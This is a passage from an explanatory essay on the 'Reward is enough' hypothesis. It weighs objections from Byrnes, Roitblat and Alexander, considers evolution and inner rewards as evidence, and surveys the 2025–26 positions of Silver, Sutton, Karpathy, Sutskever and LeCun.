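As in textbook reinforcement learning, the bird could instead receive its reward only when it attracts a mate, and learn a value function that links practice to that reward. To learn this by trial and error, it would have to grow up many times, practising a lot in some lives and little in others. Evolution has acted on many generations of birds, so it could build in signals that no single bird has time to discover.

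Training a whole brain on a single reward signal would also distort perception. Byrnes imagines a camper called Ned whose whole brain adjusts after every shock to make that shock less likely. When a huge spider runs at him, Ned becomes less keen on camping, which is reasonable. He also becomes less likely to open his eyes when he hears a scuttling sound, and less likely to recognise a spider when he sees one. Byrnes argues that brains avoid this kind of wishful thinking by training low-level perception by prediction rather than by reward. Temporal-difference learning avoids a similar problem by adjusting the value function to make its predictions accurate rather than high.

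Byrnes concludes that the hypothesis is trivially true if "reward" means reproductive success over many generations, and mostly false if it means one signal within a lifetime. Silver and colleagues can reply that they allow an agent to pursue subgoals of its own, such as predicting what it will observe, as long as these help it earn reward later. Byrnes anticipated this reply and accepts it, but he had understood the paper to mean something else. The reply defends the hypothesis but makes it less useful to an engineer, who, having chosen a reward, must still supply the other signals or find an algorithm that will discover them.

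### Actions to choose from

Rewards can only select among actions that an agent already produces, and Roitblat thinks this leaves most of intelligence unexplained. For example, a mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar. AlphaZero had the rules and a search method from the start, so it never had to discover that it was playing a game or that it should only make legal moves.

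However, a few simple actions can be combined to do a great deal. An agent that can press any of 100 keys can type 10²⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 characters, and some of them are programs that could control other machines. Such an agent has enough actions but has difficulty finding the useful combinations, as with the twelve-digit code, so the objection counts mainly against the conjecture about trial and error.

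Roitblat would probably not be satisfied, because he also thinks a general intelligence must choose its own way of representing a problem. He writes that people currently reduce problems to a form that a program can solve by adjusting numbers. MuZero is a partial counterexample, since it learned its own representation of the board and its own model of the game. But people still decided what counted as a move and as a win.

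### A reward for designing learners

Alexander reads Silver's argument as inductive. Silver goes through knowledge, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation and imitation, and finds that reward could account for each. It doesn't follow that reward accounts for everything people can do. Alexander's test case is the ability to design reinforcement learners. If people have this ability, a machine with general intelligence should have it too, so he asks what environment would reward it.

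He proposes one that works like this:

1. The environment asks the agent to write a new learning agent, its "child", in exactly k keystrokes, where k changes at random.
2. The agent also has to prove, within the same k keystrokes, that the child really is an agent, meaning that it will always produce an action and never get stuck.
3. The environment measures how good the child is and pays the parent that number as a reward. If the proof is missing or wrong, it pays −1.

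The proof is necessary because no general procedure can tell whether a program will get stuck. Fixing k prevents the agent from earning more by typing many short, low-value children. Suppose a trivial child is worth 1 point and takes 10 keystrokes, while a better one is worth 2 points and takes 100. An agent that could choose the length would type the trivial child ten times and earn 10 points instead of 2 with the same 100 keystrokes.

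The result then depends on the measure of how good a child is. Legg and Hutter's would be a natural choice, but nobody can compute it. An approximation might work, or it might reward children that do well only on the approximation. Alexander would like to see researchers try this, although he doubts the results would be dramatic.

A defender could say that no special environment is needed, because a pebble collector in the real world would benefit from designing better learners to collect pebbles. Alexander answers that we can't be sure of this, since a clever enough agent might find a way to earn the reward without designing them. Silver has said in an interview that Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to discover a reinforcement-learning algorithm that outperformed those designed by people. This suggests that the skill can be learned, but the researchers deliberately rewarded it,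 so the result doesn't show that the skill would emerge from a reward for something else.

### Evolution

Evolution seems to prove that reward can be enough for general intelligence. It favoured whatever reproduced in a complex world, and after a few billion years it had produced people. Sutton cited evolution as an example when he told AIhub that a simple goal can lead to enormous complexity.

Alexander doubts that evolution fits the framework at all, because nothing hands out rewards. Mutations that suit the surroundings spread, and others die out. It is also unclear what number evolution would maximise. A mutation might make animals more fertile but less able to survive heat. The mutants could outbreed the rest for many generations until one heat wave killed them all. The first mutant would have scored highly on number of children, but an accurate score would depend on descendants who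 did not yet exist.

Evolution shows that variation and selection can produce general intelligence without a teacher. The objection to calling evolution reinforcement learning is a good one, but this existence proof does not depend on an exact match between the two. Reproduction is roughly a success-or-failure signal, since an animal either leaves offspring or doesn't, and its death doesn't show which of its features were responsible.

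A signal like this carries very little information per life. If a fish lays 1,000 eggs and the population stays the same size, about two of the young survive to replace their parents. At that success rate of 0.2%, each life provides at most about 0.02 bits. Evolution made up for this with a very large number of lives. A population of a million animals with one generation a year would go through 10¹⁴ lives in a hundred million years, which is over two million times the number of chess games AlphaZero played in training.

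Evolution also continued despite fatal mistakes, because some individuals died while more cautious ones went on breeding. A fleet of robots can likewise lose some members and carry on, but an engineer with only one robot can't rely on this.

The evolution of human intelligence is even weaker evidence for the claim that a rich world requires every ability. Bacteria have been evolving for as long as our ancestors, and they reproduce extremely well without language or planning. Silver and colleagues could reply that their claim is about good maximisers, and that a bacterium has too little machinery to be one. Yet selection did not produce more machinery in most lineages, presumably because a bigger brain takes energy that those organisms could put into reproducing. Evolution shows that pressure to reproduce can lead to human intelligence but that it usually does not.

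### Where rewards come from

An animal that learned only from reproductive success would learn almost nothing, because the signal arrives late or never. Animals learn instead from hunger, pain, warmth, company and other signals that arrive many times a day. In 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked where such rewards come from. Singh later co-wrote *Reward is enough*.

Their answer separates fitness, which evolution selects for, from the reward that an animal learns from. Write F(h) for the fitness that results from a life h. The best reward is the one that leads to the highest average fitness in animals that learn from it:

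r* = the reward r for which E[F(h)] is highest, when the animal learns from r throughout h

The best reward often differs from fitness. In one simulation, an agent gained fitness only when it wasn't hungry, but it couldn't eat while it was thirsty. The agents that did best had a reward that also depended on thirst. In principle they could have learned from hunger alone that drinking leads to eating, but they learned sooner with a reward for drinking.

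An inner reward can also stop serving the purpose it evolved for. A liking for sweetness probably led our ancestors to ripe fruit, and it now leads many people to eat more sugar than is good for them.

Silver and colleagues, citing related work by Singh, Lewis and Barto, suggest that selection for fitness may explain how a baby's brain starts out, while learning from inner rewards may explain how it becomes an adult's. This fits the evidence better than a single reward for both, but it means that fitness was enough only because evolution searched for a very long time and found many more specific rewards. A designer who hopes to repeat the result has to find those rewards with much less searching.

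Sutton accepts that people have inner rewards of this kind, such as the satisfaction of understanding something. He told AIhub that this might mean reward has several dimensions, but he prefers to assume a single number for as long as he can. Singh, Lewis and Barto's account is compatible with a single number, since hunger and thirst can both contribute to one total.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

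In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton, two of the four original authors, argue that agents should now learn mainly from their own experience instead of human data. They repeat the 2021 claim cautiously, writing that there is "an argument" that one reward, if optimised very effectively, may be enough for broad intelligence. But they add that a single fixed reward does not seem to give people a machine they can steer towards whatever they want.

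The proposed solution has two levels, similar to how evolution shapes what an animal finds rewarding and the animal learns from those rewards. At the lower level, the agent learns from measurable signals in the world. At the upper level, a neural network determines which signals to reward, and users' feedback adjusts the network. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might reward a combination of heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then change that combination if the user is unhappy with the results. This is a reasonable way to correct a badly chosen reward, provided users notice the problem and can still do something about it.

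Silver and Sutton are confident about learning by trial and error, and think that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a good enough foundation. They admit that older game-playing systems never moved from simulators with precise rewards to open-ended reality. Their best recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. This supports learning from experience, but a proof checker is another simulator with a precise reward, and people supplied the initial proofs.

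Silver is now testing the conjecture commercially. He left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026). By September 2026 the company was valued at $5 billion and was trying to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). The valuation shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the idea will work.

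Sutton still holds that goals and learning are central to intelligence. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls language models a great scientific breakthrough but estimates that skill with language is only a fifth or a quarter of intelligence. His main objection is that their parameters stop changing once people start using them. He argues that because the world is so much more complex than any agent, an agent will always have to rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to its current surroundings.

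Sutton also concedes that reinforcement learning has no examples of an agent that learns a model and then plans with it, though he allows that somebody might find a counterexample. MuZero is an obvious one. Khurram Javed, his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, makes the more defensible claim in the same interview that no system does this with abstractions it discovered for itself. People plan a flight to another city without thinking about each muscle movement, but nobody has shown how a machine could learn to form such abstract steps from raw experience. Sutton thinks the solution is within reach. He therefore accepts all four premises, as long as the one about trial and error refers to algorithms that nobody has finished yet.

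Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is more critical of the method. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, he called reinforcement learning terrible, though better than what came before it. His main complaint was poor credit assignment, since rewarding a right answer also reinforces any wrong turns on the way to it. He also doubted that people use reinforcement learning much for intellectual tasks. A supporter of the hypothesis could accept both points, because they concern how an agent learns and the hypothesis concerns what intelligence is for.

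Ilya Sutskever also has doubts about how today's models learn. He told Patel in 2025 that they generalise far worse than people do. According to The Decoder, he is among the researchers who doubt that the current approach can reach superintelligence, and he founded Safe Superintelligence to look for new approaches. The Decoder also mentions Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and has since started his own company. Tworek agrees with Silver that models need to keep learning while they work.

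Yann LeCun's 2022 design departs furthest from the premise about trial and error, because its world model is learned mostly by observation. But it is compatible with the premise about goals, because its built-in ratings of predicted outcomes serve much the same purpose as a reward.
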